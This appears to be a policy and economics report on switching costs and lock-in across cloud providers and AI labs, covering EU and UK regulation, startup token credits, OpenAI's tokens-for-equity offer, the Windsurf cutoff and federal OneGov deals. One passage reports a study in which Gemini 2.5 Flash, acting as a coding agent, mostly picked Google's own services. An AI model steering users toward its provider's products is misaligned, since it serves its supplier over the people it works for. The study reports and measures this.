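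The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, regulates how customers leave a cloud provider rather than how they join. Providers may charge departing customers no more than cost until January 11, 2027, and nothing after that. The CMA's *Appendix N* records this from IBM's plans for its own fees. Providers can still charge for using two clouds side by side, but only at cost. The act also forbids providers to maintain technical, contractual and organizational obstacles to switching, according to Tech Policy Press' *UK Cloud Regulator Opts for Voluntary Commitments, Launches Microsoft Investigation*. This ban could matter more than the fee limits, since most customers complained about such obstacles. It is also much harder to enforce, because a regulator can read a fee off a price list but must argue about whether a database is needlessly different from its rivals.

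On December 8, 2026, the European Commission designated AWS and Azure as gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's rules for the largest online platforms. They are the first cloud services to be designated. Kirkwood (2026), in *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight to Cloud*, reports that they have six months to comply with duties that include making data portable and letting users switch between the software services sold through their clouds. Fines can reach 10 percent of worldwide turnover. The Commission is still investigating how well the act suits cloud services.

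**United Kingdom.** The inquiry group had recommended that the CMA's board open investigations that could place AWS and Microsoft under binding rules. In March 2026 the board chose voluntary commitments instead, as Macfarlanes' *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions* explains. Under the commitments listed in the CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026), customers who leave get free data transfer for 180 days, up from 90 at AWS and 60 at Microsoft, and this now applies to customers who move only one service. Customers who use two clouds pay for transfers at cost. The two companies also agreed to connect their data centers directly to each other's and to Google's, and to take requests from rivals whose products do not work well with theirs.

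The Stack's *AWS, Azure offer data egress sweeteners at the point of a sword* reports that Kip Meek, who had chaired the inquiry, called the board's choice sensible and pragmatic, while Simon Hansford of the smaller cloud company Civo warned that voluntary commitments are hard to enforce. Hansford's objection applies less to the fees, because AWS and Microsoft agreed to write the fee terms into UK customers' contracts, which customers can enforce. It applies fully to promises such as simpler management of several clouds.

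When the CMA checked progress in October 2026, the exit fees were gone and the first direct connections, to Google, were in place, according to Stanciuc's *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more to ease cloud* (2026). The CMA still wanted logins to be easier to manage across clouds and systems to move without extra hurdles. AWS welcomed the update. Amazon's *Delivering good outcomes for UK customers* (2026) credits AI services with giving customers unprecedented freedom to choose. Microsoft welcomed the finding that its cloud business did not need special rules, but disputed a separate proposal to impose them on its business software. The CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026) sets a deadline of February 13, 2027, for that case. In November the CMA also sent a questionnaire on how easily developers can switch, with replies due on December 3, according to EconoTimes' *U.K. CMA Seeks Evidence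 on Cloud Developers’ IAM and Kubernetes Use* (2026).

Regulators have so far moved fastest on egress fees, which most customers ranked low as a barrier, probably because they are the easiest barrier to define and remove. Hogg and Bulla (2026), of the US think tank Foundation for American Innovation, argue in *Cloud Needs More than Fee Waivers to Be Competitive* that ending egress fees does little harm and little good, and that lawmakers should target the big clouds' product bundles instead. The CMA wrote in March 2026 that the effect of the companies' steps on customers' choice remained to be seen. One customer in *Appendix O* was paying standard egress charges while moving to another provider and did not seem to be using the free program.

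### The labs as cloud customers

The labs are also customers of the clouds, on a far larger scale than any startup they subsidize. Training and serving a frontier model takes enormous numbers of specialized chips, which the big clouds own and the labs could not afford at first. The clouds invested in the labs, which spent much of the money on cloud services.

*Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, a January 2025 staff report from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), drew on internal documents the agency had demanded to examine Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and those of Amazon and Google with Anthropic. The cloud companies received equity or shares of revenue, and in some cases consultation rights, a degree of control, or exclusivity. They also got sensitive technical and business information about the labs. The labs received discounted computing and had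 to spend a large portion of the investment on their partner's cloud. The FTC's staff warned that such deals could raise a lab's switching costs, both through contracts and through the work of adapting its software to one company's chips. They presented this as a risk to watch and did not find that harm had occurred.

An investment that the lab must spend with the investor works much like a startup credit, except that the supplier also gets a stake in the recipient. OpenAI and Anthropic both took such investments and later found ways to add suppliers. Microsoft had been OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. In January 2025, it accepted a right of first refusal on new computing capacity instead, and it gave that up in October 2025. OpenAI committed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services in the October agreement, and a few days later it signed a $38 billion deal with AWS. Anthropic trains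 on Amazon's and Google's chips as well as Nvidia's, and in November 2025 it committed to buy $30 billion of computing from Azure.

The labs could use several clouds because they were growing so fast that rival clouds competed for them, and because no single cloud could supply all the capacity they needed. A startup with $100,000 of credits has neither advantage. OpenAI's new freedom to use other clouds came with a much larger commitment to Microsoft, so it became less dependent on Microsoft but still relied on it.

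This adds a second layer of dependence for recipients, since Anthropic's customers also rely indirectly on the clouds that supply its computing. The CMA found that in 2025 AI still played a limited part in how customers chose a cloud provider, and that selling access to models was a small share of the clouds' revenue, though it expected both to grow.

### What carries over to AI models

Credits are the closest parallel between cloud computing and frontier AI. In both industries, startups receive them while still choosing their designs, and the supplier hopes their bills will grow. The cloud evidence does not show that credits alone lock startups in. The CMA found no present harm to competition from them, and the French authority was concerned about their potential effects. Startups found it hard to leave a cloud provider once they had years of data and systems built on its proprietary services,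 and credits helped them reach that point sooner.

Lock-in from staff habits applies only partly to AI. The CMA listed staff's lack of transferable skills among the barriers to switching clouds. Each cloud has its own vocabulary, controls and certificates, and engineers build careers on one of them. Chatbots are easier to switch, since someone who can instruct Claude in plain English can immediately do the same with Gemini. The difference between clouds and chatbots is smaller for companies that, like Tursio, have tuned their prompts to one model.

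What happened in cloud computing gives most reason to worry about bundled tools. In the CMA's view, Microsoft's software licenses did harm because Microsoft already controlled products that businesses needed and could make them cheaper or better on its own cloud. Microsoft now builds its AI assistant, Copilot, into Windows and Office, and the CMA plans to check whether customers can freely choose other AI tools. Google can do something similar with its email and documents. OpenAI and Anthropic are less likely to do this because they have no comparable older products to attach their models to, though their coding tools and hosted agents could serve the same purpose.

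A cloud customer can also count AI models toward its spending commitment. Suppose it has promised to spend £10 million and is on course to spend £9 million. It will owe the remaining million anyway, so the first million pounds of Claude or GPT it buys through that cloud costs it nothing extra. The customer can still choose a rival lab that sells only directly, or an open-weight model on another host, but its existing cloud contract means those options have to compete with a price of zero.

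Stored data is the biggest difference between lock-in to cloud providers and lock-in to AI labs. Egress fees matter when a customer has petabytes to move, but an AI customer's prompts, test cases and examples are tiny by comparison. A gigabyte of plain text holds roughly 250 million tokens. Moving it out of AWS costs 9 cents at the top list price, while having Claude Opus 5.5 read it once costs $1,000. A ban on exit fees, the main thing European law has achieved for cloud customers, would therefore do almost nothing for customers of AI labs. Most of the data that does make it hard for them to switch is stored in the cloud with their application, which encourages them to use whichever models that cloud sells. Lock-in to the labs could increase if they store more of their customers' documents and agents' memories on their own servers.

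Moving a cloud application can mean rewriting its database code, access rules and monitoring. Changing an AI model can take only a few lines of code, as it did for the median prompt-only project in Kim's sample, because many AI providers accept the same request format. But models from two labs will answer the same prompt differently, whereas servers from two clouds will give the same result for the same program. AI customers therefore do less rewriting and more checking of the model's behavior, which can't be finished the way a rewrite can. They also have to repeat the work more often, because labs retire models far faster than clouds retire basic services.

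The leading AI model has changed more often than the leading cloud providers. AWS and Microsoft have led the cloud market for over a decade, and the CMA expected their position to last. The most-used model on OpenRouter in 2025 kept its place for a few months. Frequent changes at the top give customers more reasons to leave and rivals more chances to win them. They also give engineering teams enough reason to keep their applications portable rather than build deeply on one model. Cloud customers had little reason to do this, because the provider they chose was likely to stay good.

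AI is also reducing switching costs in the cloud. AWS and Microsoft now offer AI agents that help customers move applications, so far mostly from their own servers into the cloud. The CMA expects coding agents to reduce the engineering work of switching between clouds, at least to some degree. The same agents can rewrite prompts and run test suites for a customer that wants to change labs, but they cannot do a bank's security approval or retrain its staff. As the engineering work shrinks, approvals, contracts and habits will make up more of the remaining switching cost.

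## Credits and token investments for startups

When the CMA cleared cloud credits in 2025, it warned that they could start to harm competition if they grew. In May 2026, OpenAI offered some startups from one accelerator $2 million each in tokens. That was four times what AWS had planned to give companies from the same accelerator in early 2024, according to Entrepreneur's *Amazon's Free Credits for Startups Now Cover the Use of AI Models*.

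### The offers of 2026

Y Combinator is a startup accelerator that invests in about 200 new American and foreign companies four times a year and introduces them to investors and customers. On May 19, Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI and used to run Y Combinator, offered every startup in the current class $2 million in tokens in exchange for equity. TechCrunch's *Sam Altman makes ‘mic drop’ offer to every Y Combinator startup* (2026) counted about 169 companies in the class, so the tokens offered were worth roughly $338 million at face value.

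Anthropic responded by raising its offer of credits from $30,000 to $500,000, without asking for equity. OpenAI then matched the $500,000 on the same terms and kept a further $1.5 million as an option for startups willing to give up shares. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic are giving away millions in computing power*, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report, estimates that the two labs together could give Y Combinator companies up to $800 million a year in equity-free credits. If every company also took OpenAI's option, the total would rise by $1.2 billion.

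Some founders told the Journal that their offers of tokens and cloud computing totaled more than $3 million, about the size of the median American seed round (a startup's first substantial fundraising). OODA Loop's *AI Giants Are Handing Out Tons of Free Computing Power* reports that some founders could put off raising money, while others played the AI companies off against one another.

Startups outside Y Combinator get less, and the labs often don't publish the amounts. *AI credits for startups in 2026* (2026), a guide by Fin, which sells customer-service software to startups, found that OpenAI sends founders to a few venture capital firms, including Sequoia and Andreessen Horowitz, to get credits. A founder without such an investor has little chance of getting them. OpenAI's credits expire after a year unless it specifies otherwise.

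In May 2026, Anthropic's program page was aimed at venture-backed startups. By August the company also accepted applications from other startups, though Fin reported that in practice it looked for institutional funding. Applicants had to be less than four years old and could not have received Anthropic startup credits before. The program was full by October 30, according to *Claude startup credits while the cohort is full* (2026). Startups with a partner investor can still get up to $100,000.

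The cloud companies' programs differ mainly in which models their credits cover:

| Program | Largest amount | Who qualifies | What the credits buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $500,000, plus $1.5 million for equity | Y Combinator startups | OpenAI's models |
| Anthropic | $500,000 | Y Combinator startups | Anthropic's models |
| Google Cloud | $350,000 | AI startups with institutional funding | Google's cloud and Gemini, but not Claude |
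| AWS Activate | $200,000 or more | Startups invited through an AWS partner | AWS's cloud, including Claude |
| Microsoft | $150,000 | Startups that apply and reach set milestones | Microsoft's cloud, but not Claude |

The amounts for the cloud companies come from Fin. A Google spokesperson told the Journal that the maximum is higher, at $500,000, and that startups can also get early access to Gemini models and occasional help from DeepMind engineers. Google's credits last two years, according to Fin's *Startup Programs Compared 2026* (2026), and some recipients can get a separate $10,000 for other developers' models, including Claude. Anthropic's startup credits work only on its own API, so a startup cannot use them to buy Claude through the cloud company that hosts the rest of its product.

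Neither the program pages nor the press reports mention a clause that forbids recipients from using a rival's models, although TechCrunch had not seen the terms of OpenAI's equity deal. Even if the French limits on cloud credits applied to AI labs, they would change little, because OpenAI's ordinary credits already expire after a year and do not require exclusivity.

### How tokens for equity work

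Ordinary credits are free to startups, but in OpenAI's equity deal, startups receive tokens now in exchange for future shares. The deal uses a contract that Y Combinator calls a SAFE (simple agreement for future equity). Young companies use SAFEs because nobody yet knows what they are worth. OpenAI receives its shares when investors first agree on a valuation, typically in the Series A funding round.

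OpenAI's stake is then roughly the value of the tokens divided by the valuation. For $2 million in tokens, it would get 10 percent of a company valued at $20 million, 2 percent at $100 million and 0.4 percent at $500 million. The SAFE is uncapped, so it sets no maximum valuation for this calculation. With a cap of $20 million, a startup valued at $100 million would still give up 10 percent. The lack of a cap therefore lets founders keep more of the company if it does well.

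The stake is worth about $2 million at conversion whatever the valuation, but the tokens may be worth much less to the startup. If a startup would have spent $600,000 on OpenAI's models over the year, the equity-free credits cover $500,000 of that. If it also takes the optional $1.5 million in tokens, it saves only another $100,000 in cash, and the other $1.4 million pays for usage it had not planned. In return it gives up shares worth $1.5 million, provided it survives to raise a priced round. This is a poor deal unless the additional usage makes the product much better. For a startup that would have spent $2 million on tokens anyway, they are almost as good as cash.

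At the 40 percent serving cost assumed earlier, OpenAI would spend $600,000 to provide tokens with a face value of $1.5 million. It would spend less if the startup left some unused, and TechCrunch notes that falling computing costs could make the tokens much cheaper to produce by the time startups use them. OpenAI could therefore profit from shares that a cash investor would find fairly priced.

A lab that gives startups free credits recovers the cost only from those that stay and pay. If OpenAI takes equity in return for credits, it gains from a startup's success even if the startup later moves to Claude, so the equity deal depends less on lock-in. TechCrunch suggests that owning a stake may also give OpenAI more reason to want the startup to do well.

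But a 2 percent stake would do little to stop OpenAI from exploiting a locked-in startup. Suppose OpenAI could overcharge the startup by $100,000 a year. If investors value the startup at 20 times its annual profit, the overcharge would reduce its value by $2 million and the value of OpenAI's stake by $40,000. OpenAI would gain $100,000 every year for a one-time loss of $40,000.

The investor Jason Calacanis warned founders that OpenAI might study what they build and copy it. Calacanis runs a competing accelerator, and TechCrunch points out that OpenAI could copy a customer that pays cash just as easily. The data terms matter more to this risk than the equity. For example, according to Fin, Google uses what people submit on its free Gemini tier to improve its products, but not what they submit on paid tiers.

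Founders also have a limited amount of equity to give. Y Combinator already takes 7 percent for $500,000, seed investors often take another 20 percent, and early employees expect shares too. Another 2 percent matters little, but another 10 percent would be a lot to give up for something the startup can use with only one supplier.

### What is known about switching

It is too early to tell whether the 2026 recipients will stay with their labs, because a one-year credit that began in June 2026 runs until June 2027. A good test would compare them with similar startups that got no credits. Anthropic may have created such a group by accident, because it turned away applicants who were still under review when its program filled up, according to its *Claude Startups*. Those startups had also wanted to build on Claude. If the accepted startups were still much more likely to use Claude in 2028, long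 after the credits had run out, the credits would probably be part of the reason. The comparison would be imperfect because early applicants may have been keener on Claude from the start.

The best evidence so far covers model customers in general. Fradkin collected daily usage data for 249 models on OpenRouter between January and April 2025. Usage of major new models jumped at release and settled within a few weeks. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.7, usage of Claude Sonnet 3.5 fell, but Fradkin saw no clear drop for DeepSeek, GPT-4o or Llama. Demirer and colleagues found that the older Claude lost almost exactly as much usage as the newer one gained, and that much the same happened when Claude Sonnet 4 came out.

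Customers who upgrade within one family of models may be locked in or may simply like those models. The data cannot distinguish these explanations because they show only each model's total usage. If some customers left Claude for Gemini while an equal number moved the other way, neither total would change. The method also assumes that nothing else, such as a large new app joining OpenRouter, affected demand around the time of a release.

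Shifts in the labs' shares of OpenRouter usage suggest a more open market. Anthropic's share peaked at about 50 percent in early 2025. By mid-year Google led with just over 40 percent, and xAI moved ahead after releasing a cheap coding model in August. The share of open-weight models rose from 25 percent to 45 percent and fell back to 25 percent within the year.

These swings are weaker evidence of switching than they look. Daily usage on OpenRouter grew about fivefold between January and April 2025. With that growth, a lab whose share fell from 50 to 25 percent would still sell two and a half times as many tokens as before. It might not have lost a single customer, because its rivals could have gained share by winning more of the new work. Startups can benefit from that competition when they choose their first model, but it is weak evidence of how easily they can switch later.

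OpenRouter data also tend to miss startups that have credits from labs. A startup with free Claude credits can spend them directly with Anthropic and has little reason to go through OpenRouter, which charges a fee of about 5 percent even when customers use their own account with a lab.

Fradkin's finding of multihoming in popular apps is also limited evidence, because users choose the models in coding tools such as Cline. A mix of models across the whole app doesn't show that any one user or company relies on two suppliers.

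The Microsoft data are better in this respect because they follow individual firms. The share using more than one model in a month rose from about 25 percent in mid-2023 to about 50 percent in mid-2025. A substantial minority of those firms gave a second model at least 15 percent of their usage, so they could move some work quickly if their main model got worse. But nearly all the models were OpenAI's, so the trend is weak evidence of how ready firms were to leave OpenAI. Two of the study's four authors work at Microsoft, which sells those models, and one has a post at Amazon, though they state that their views are not the companies'.

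Labs have shown little sign so far of raising list prices once customers depend on them. Demirer and colleagues found that prices of closed models changed in only 1.8 percent of the weeks they observed. New versions of Claude Sonnet also came out at the same price as the old ones. A lab's markup can still grow at a steady price if its costs are falling.

Most other evidence on how businesses choose models comes from surveys, and some of the best-known surveys come from investors in the labs. Menlo Ventures has a large stake in Anthropic, and Andreessen Horowitz has invested in OpenAI. Both gain if their labs' customers look numerous and loyal, so usage data deserve more weight. *Contested Ground* (2025), by the economic consultancy Charles River Associates, argues that businesses use several AI providers because they learned to be wary of lock-in during earlier technology shifts. The Microsoft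 figures are a reason for some caution about this argument, since a company can have accounts with three labs and still send almost all its work to one.

### Anthropic's cutoff of Windsurf

Besides offering credits and setting prices, a lab can affect a startup by cutting its access to models. Anthropic did this in June 2025 to Windsurf, whose coding tool let programmers choose between models from several labs. Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, wrote on June 3 that Anthropic had decided to cut nearly all of the company's direct capacity for Claude 3 models, including Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 3.7, "with less than five days of notice." *Windsurf says Anthropic is limiting its direct access to Claude AI models* (2025) adds that a few weeks earlier Anthropic had not given Windsurf direct access to Claude 4 at launch. Competing tools such as Cursor and Devin did get direct access, according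 to The American Bazaar.

Windsurf rented more Claude capacity from other companies that host the model. It also cut its price for Gemini 2.5 Pro by a quarter to draw users away from Claude, and stopped offering the affected Claude models directly to free and trial users, according to Neowin's *Anthropic cuts off Windsurf's Claude 3.x access*. Users could connect their own Anthropic accounts to Windsurf, but this was more complicated and expensive. The company expected some short-term capacity problems and said it should otherwise be fine.

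Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said Anthropic cut Windsurf's access to Claude mainly because OpenAI was reportedly buying Windsurf for $3 billion. He thought it would be strange for Anthropic to supply a rival lab with its own model, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). Kaplan also said that Anthropic was short of computing power and wanted to save it for customers that would keep working with the company. Neither OpenAI nor Windsurf had confirmed the takeover (Techzine, 2025), and it later fell through.

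Anthropic had an understandable reason not to supply a competitor, and it had to ration scarce computing power. But Windsurf lost most of its supply because of what another company might do, and had only a few days to find a replacement. The notice that labs promise before retiring a model didn't help, because Anthropic hadn't retired the models and kept serving them to everyone else. To protect itself, a startup would need a contract that guarantees either a certain amount of capacity or a set period of notice before the lab takes it away.

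Windsurf was not locked in to Anthropic in the sense used here, because it did not want to leave. It already offered models from several labs, which helped it survive the cutoff. But many of its users wanted Claude in particular, so the other models were not a full substitute. Using several labs' models protects a startup much better when its customers do not care, or do not know, which model it uses.

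There is no sign so far that a startup that takes OpenAI's tokens for equity will lose access to Claude. Anthropic offered its $500,000 to the same Y Combinator companies after OpenAI had asked them for shares, so it evidently does not treat a small OpenAI stake the way it treats a takeover.

### Rival credits and agent tools

Competition between the labs is the main reason to think credits leave startups free to move. A rival's credits can pay for comparisons at the start and also cover the cost of a later move. The startup in the earlier example had a switching cost of $240,000 and a monthly bill of $100,000. A $500,000 credit from a rival would pay its bills for five months and leave it $260,000 better off after the move. To keep the startup, its current lab would have to charge almost 11 percent less than the rival over two years.

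This protection is temporary. Anthropic's program was for companies less than four years old that had not already received its startup credits. A startup that takes credits from both labs in its first year has used up Anthropic's offer and may not get another when it wants to switch in its third year. It will then have to rely on ordinary price competition, and switching will probably be harder because it will have more prompts and tools to move and more staff to retrain.

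Some startups switch quickly. Scott Dietzen, chief executive of the coding company Augment Code, said in a testimonial for Anthropic that his company had moved its production site to Claude in a weekend because of the model's quality. A company that can adopt Claude in a weekend can probably leave it fairly quickly too, at least until it builds more around it. Anthropic chose the testimonial, though, so most moves probably take longer. Demand for software that makes switching easier also seems to be growing. In August 2026 the payments company Stripe agreed to buy OpenRouter, which makes such software, according to *The AI Model Wars Are Creating a Market for Routers* (2026), a blog post by the finance-software company DualEntry.

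Credits seem more likely to lock in startups that build agents. Credits that expire within a year encourage startups to use a lot of tokens quickly, and agents use far more tokens than simple chatbots. Anthropic's program page promotes Managed Agents, its service for building and running agents, alongside its API. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* explains that each provider has its own format for letting a model call other software, so a startup that switches providers has to adapt its tools as well as export any memory stored with the lab.

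Caching also gives a startup a reason to keep an agent with one lab during a task. Lu and colleagues sent the same 200,000-token history to a provider that had already cached it and to another that had not. The first call to the new provider cost about 26 times as much, even though the new provider was 44 percent cheaper than the old one would have been without its cache. A startup therefore saves money by finishing a task with the provider it started with, but the cache gives it no reason to use the same provider for the next task.

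Coding agents may be a less obvious source of dependence. Many startups now have an AI model write much of their product, and the model has to choose databases, storage and other services for it. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (2026) tested whether models prefer services from their own company. Working as an agent, Gemini 2.5 Flash chose Google's services 71 percent of the time, compared with 18 to 42 percent for three models from other developers (DeepSeek V3.2, Mistral Large 3 and Grok 4.1 Fast). GPT-5.4 showed much less bias, choosing services from Microsoft or OpenAI 27 percent of the time, compared with 15 to 25 percent for the same three models.

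The Gemini result matters most for startups with Google credits, because the credits can pay for both the coding model and the services it picks. A founder who never compared databases could end up with one that only Google offers, and moving a database is much harder than changing a model. Founders can largely avoid this by telling the agent which services to use, if they know the choice matters.

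Two startups could therefore take the same $500,000 and differ greatly in how easily they can switch labs later. One might keep its agents' tools and memory on its own servers and test a second lab's model every few months, so it can pay the better lab when the credits run out. The other might build everything on one lab's agent service and let that lab's model choose the rest of its software. Switching would then be harder, but the startup could build faster in its first year, which may decide whether it survives, and many founders would reasonably accept that tradeoff.

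## Government access deals and the Pentagon's move away from Claude

US federal agencies got AI on easier terms than Y Combinator's startups. From August 2025, an agency of any size could give its whole staff ChatGPT for $1 a year. Two events in 2026 tested how dependent agencies had become. In February, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to phase out Claude, then the only frontier model known to run on its classified networks. In the autumn, the cheap civilian deals began to expire.

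### A dollar per agency

In August 2025, the General Services Administration (GSA) announced a deal with OpenAI that gave each participating agency a year of ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organizations. OpenAI also allowed unlimited use of its advanced models for 60 days, offered federal staff training and a user community, and brought in two consulting firms to help agencies get started, according to its *Providing ChatGPT to the entire U.S. federal workforce* (2025). Google charged 47 cents per agency for Gemini. Anthropic charged $1 for Claude, though FedScoop's articles differ on whether that was per agency or per user. Even at $1 per user, an agency with 10,000 staff would have paid only $10,000.

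In May 2026, a GSA official said that agencies had placed more than 120 orders for OneGov's AI products, making them available to about 3.4 million people. Far fewer may use them. OpenAI told FedScoop that it had over 1 million users, including those in state and local governments. GSA (2026) puts the savings from the AI deals at about $1.4 billion, or $400 for each of the 3.5 million employees it says the deals cover. If that is what the same access would have cost at ordinary prices, it overstates the real saving, because many agencies would have bought less or nothing, but it gives a rough idea of what renewing at full price could have cost.

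The benefit could also be large. OpenAI cited a pilot in Pennsylvania in which state employees saved an average of about 95 minutes a day on routine tasks. A lab has an incentive to cite its best pilot, but even a tenth of that saving, 9.5 minutes a day, would come to about 35 hours over 220 working days. That time is worth roughly $1,740 for an employee who costs $50 an hour. An agency could pay $400 for that employee's access and still come out well ahead, even if it were locked in.

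Agencies knew little about what would follow the promotional year. Carahsoft, a government software distributor, said that Gemini customers would have to renew at a per-user price and that the price of ChatGPT would depend on the number of users. For Claude, it gave only the date access would end. Greg Barbaccia, then the federal chief information officer, expected the labs to base their new prices on each agency's usage and the cost of serving it. *OneGov savings balloon to over $1.6B as agencies weigh future of AI* (Robles, 2026) reports that in August 2026 GSA did not answer FedScoop's questions about renewal, although an official had said that some OneGov extensions were already agreed.

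### Tillipman's case against nominal prices

Section 3.501 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for most federal contracts, defines buying-in as offering a price below expected costs in the hope of raising the contract amount after the award or winning follow-on contracts at inflated prices. Contracting officers must try to keep suppliers from recovering their losses in these ways. They should seek a price commitment for as much of the program as is practical, through multiyear contracts or options with prices set in advance.

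Tillipman applied this idea to OneGov in a March 2026 paper, arguing that a nominal price makes adoption look exciting and low-risk while the real costs arrive later. During the promotional year, staff build the chatbot into their workflows, and the agency loses some of its capacity to work without it. When the year ends, the agency must weigh the new price against the disruption of stopping. Tillipman concludes that "the leverage agencies have today will not survive renewal." Tillipman also compared promotional prices with resellers' published prices and found that the gap could be substantial.

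A $1 price does not prove buying-in, because the definition depends on what the supplier expects to do later. A lab may only want a foothold in a large market where it can earn an ordinary margin. The FAR's main safeguard, having the supplier commit in advance to prices for the following years, works without proof of intent.

Lost capacity makes it harder for an agency to stop paying for AI altogether, but it does not by itself tie the agency to one lab, because the agency could still buy from another. The risk that staff will keep using AI tools without approval also makes stopping harder. In a Thomson Reuters survey cited by FedScoop, 27 percent of government professionals already reported using unapproved tools.

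Laura Stanton, acting head of GSA's purchasing arm, said that agencies get different terms and lose bargaining power when they buy separately, and that OneGov lets the government negotiate as one customer. Stanton and Tillipman could both be right. Negotiating as one customer gets the government a better price than buying separately would, but the government still has less bargaining power if millions of its employees already use the product.

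Tillipman's remedies would bind the labs before agencies become dependent. An agency would fix the post-promotional price before adopting a tool, run the discounted period as a limited pilot, and track which work came to depend on which supplier. GSA would admit a lab to OneGov only if it published the terms for the whole life of the deal. However, a lab that must commit to a later price may offer a smaller discount at the start. A fixed price could also leave agencies paying too much if the market price fell. An option to buy at the agreed price avoids that problem, because the agency can buy elsewhere if the price is no longer good.

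### What the renewals brought

OpenAI announced its new terms on September 10, 2026, three weeks before the old deal ended. Anthropic extended its $1 deal by a month and announced new terms four days before the extension ran out. Google extended its deal to November 15, let it expire, and extended it again two days later.

| Lab | Promotional price | Extended to | Terms after the promotion |
|---|---|---|---|
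| OpenAI | $1 per agency | Not extended | 50% off tokens, no minimum, until December 31, 2028 |
| Anthropic | $1 | October 31, 2026 | 40% off tokens, no minimum |
| Google | $0.47 per agency | February 28, 2027 | Not announced |

*GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026) gives the Anthropic terms, and *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* (Will, 2026) gives the Google dates. OpenAI also waived a license fee of $15 per user per month, which would have come to $180 million a year for a million users, according to *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* (Will, 2026).

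These results are better for agencies than Tillipman's argument suggests. OpenAI gave up the per-user pricing that Carahsoft had described and committed to a discount for 27 months, which resembles the multiyear commitment that the FAR recommends. OpenAI probably did so mainly because agencies had nearly free access to three labs' chatbots at once. It could not charge much for ChatGPT while Google was still offering Gemini for 47 cents.

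But a discount is hard to judge without knowing what the government would have paid otherwise. Companies that spend hundreds of millions on tokens probably negotiate discounts too, and nobody publishes them. The 50 percent also comes off OpenAI's list price, which OpenAI can change or replace with the price of a newer model. Barbaccia had hoped for prices based on the cost of serving each agency, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published those costs.

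The lack of a minimum purchase makes it easier to leave. Unlike a cloud customer with a committed-spend discount, an agency can move half its ChatGPT usage to Claude and keep the same percentage discount on each. The difference between the two discounts is a rough measure of how much dependence could cost. If the same work cost as much at both labs' list prices, an agency that stayed with Claude would pay 20 percent more than with ChatGPT. By the bound on premiums, staying makes sense over 27 months only if switching would cost more than about five months' bills.

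Wilkinson cites warnings from the research firms Gartner and Forrester that paying by the token makes costs hard to predict and that a few heavy users can account for most of them. Suppose an agency has 10,000 staff, and each typically sends Claude Opus 5.5 a million tokens a month and gets 100,000 back. At 40 percent off, that costs $3.60 per person, or $36,000 a month for the agency. If 500 of them build agents that use 50 times as many tokens, the monthly bill rises to about $124,000, and those 500 people account for 72 percent of it.

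Employees easily form such habits in a year when extra usage costs the agency nothing, and they keep their workflows when the price changes. An agency could respond by capping usage or sending simple requests to a cheaper model, without switching labs.

The short notice may have weakened agencies more than the prices did. No agency can compare rivals, complete a security review and retrain staff in the four days between Anthropic's announcement and the end of its old deal. Agencies also plan their budgets long before the fiscal year starts on October 1, so even OpenAI's three weeks' notice came too late to budget for the new charges. Anthropic's terms were reasonable, but an agency that depended on Claude would have had to accept worse ones, at least for a few months. If GSA had published the terms a year earlier, as Tillipman proposes, agencies would have avoided this weakness, with little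 burden on anyone.

A harder test will come at the end of 2028, when OpenAI's discount ends and some federal staff will have used ChatGPT for more than three years. State, local and tribal governments can also buy on the new terms, which OpenAI says extend access to about 23 million people. Many of those people were not covered by the $1 promotional year. If federal agencies are still much more likely than similar state agencies to use ChatGPT in 2028, the promotional year will probably be part of the reason.

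### Federal guidance and a contested contract clause

GSA says its deals with OpenAI support M-25-22, a 2025 White House budget office memorandum on how agencies should buy AI. The memorandum tells agencies to guard against vendor lock-in, including through contract terms on moving data and models, transferring knowledge and making prices clear. The $1 deals fit that advice poorly because agencies adopted the tools without a public renewal price. The 2026 terms fit it better, but a discount doesn't by itself make an agency's workflows easier to move to another vendor.

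Tillipman (2026) concludes in *What Rights Do AI Companies Have in Government Contracts?* that the government's failure to secure transparency and audit rights matters more than the public argument over who may restrict its use of AI. An agency without audit rights cannot examine its supplier's systems, even if it is free to leave.

GSA proposed its own remedy in early 2026, a standard contract clause (552.239-7001). Tillipman (2026), in *The GSA's Draft AI Clause Is Governance by Sledgehammer*, agrees that the clause addresses real gaps, including weak exit rights, too little authority to test systems and unchecked dependence on vendors. Tillipman objects that it combines these protections with sourcing rules and politically motivated conditions in a single default clause. For example, the draft would bar AI systems from refusing a request because of their supplier's policies.

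That condition could weaken the clause's protections. Exit rights are worth most when an agency has several good suppliers to move to, and a lab that refused the condition would have to stop selling through GSA. Companies including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia also complained that even the revised clause might exclude open-source AI (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). Excluding it would take away the models that an agency could keep running on its own servers after a dispute with a supplier.

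Britain's agreements with the labs are looser. Its government signed non-binding memorandums of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025 and with OpenAI that July. They set out areas to explore together, such as the use of models in public services. A British department that wants ChatGPT still has to buy it, and the memorandums don't give millions of civil servants a free year with a useful tool, so they don't create habits or workflows on the scale of OneGov. They carry a subtler risk, because a lab that has spent two years advising a government on how to use AI may know more than its rivals when the contract is advertised.

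### The Pentagon's reliance on one model

The Pentagon came to depend on Claude without an initial giveaway. In late 2024, Anthropic became the first AI company to meet the Pentagon's security requirements for classified networks. In July 2025, the department gave it a two-year prototype agreement worth up to $200 million. Claude also ran inside the Maven Smart System, software from the defense company Palantir that the military uses for intelligence analysis and targeting. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said Anthropic became deeply embedded partly because its rivals had been less aggressive in sending engineers to work with customers.

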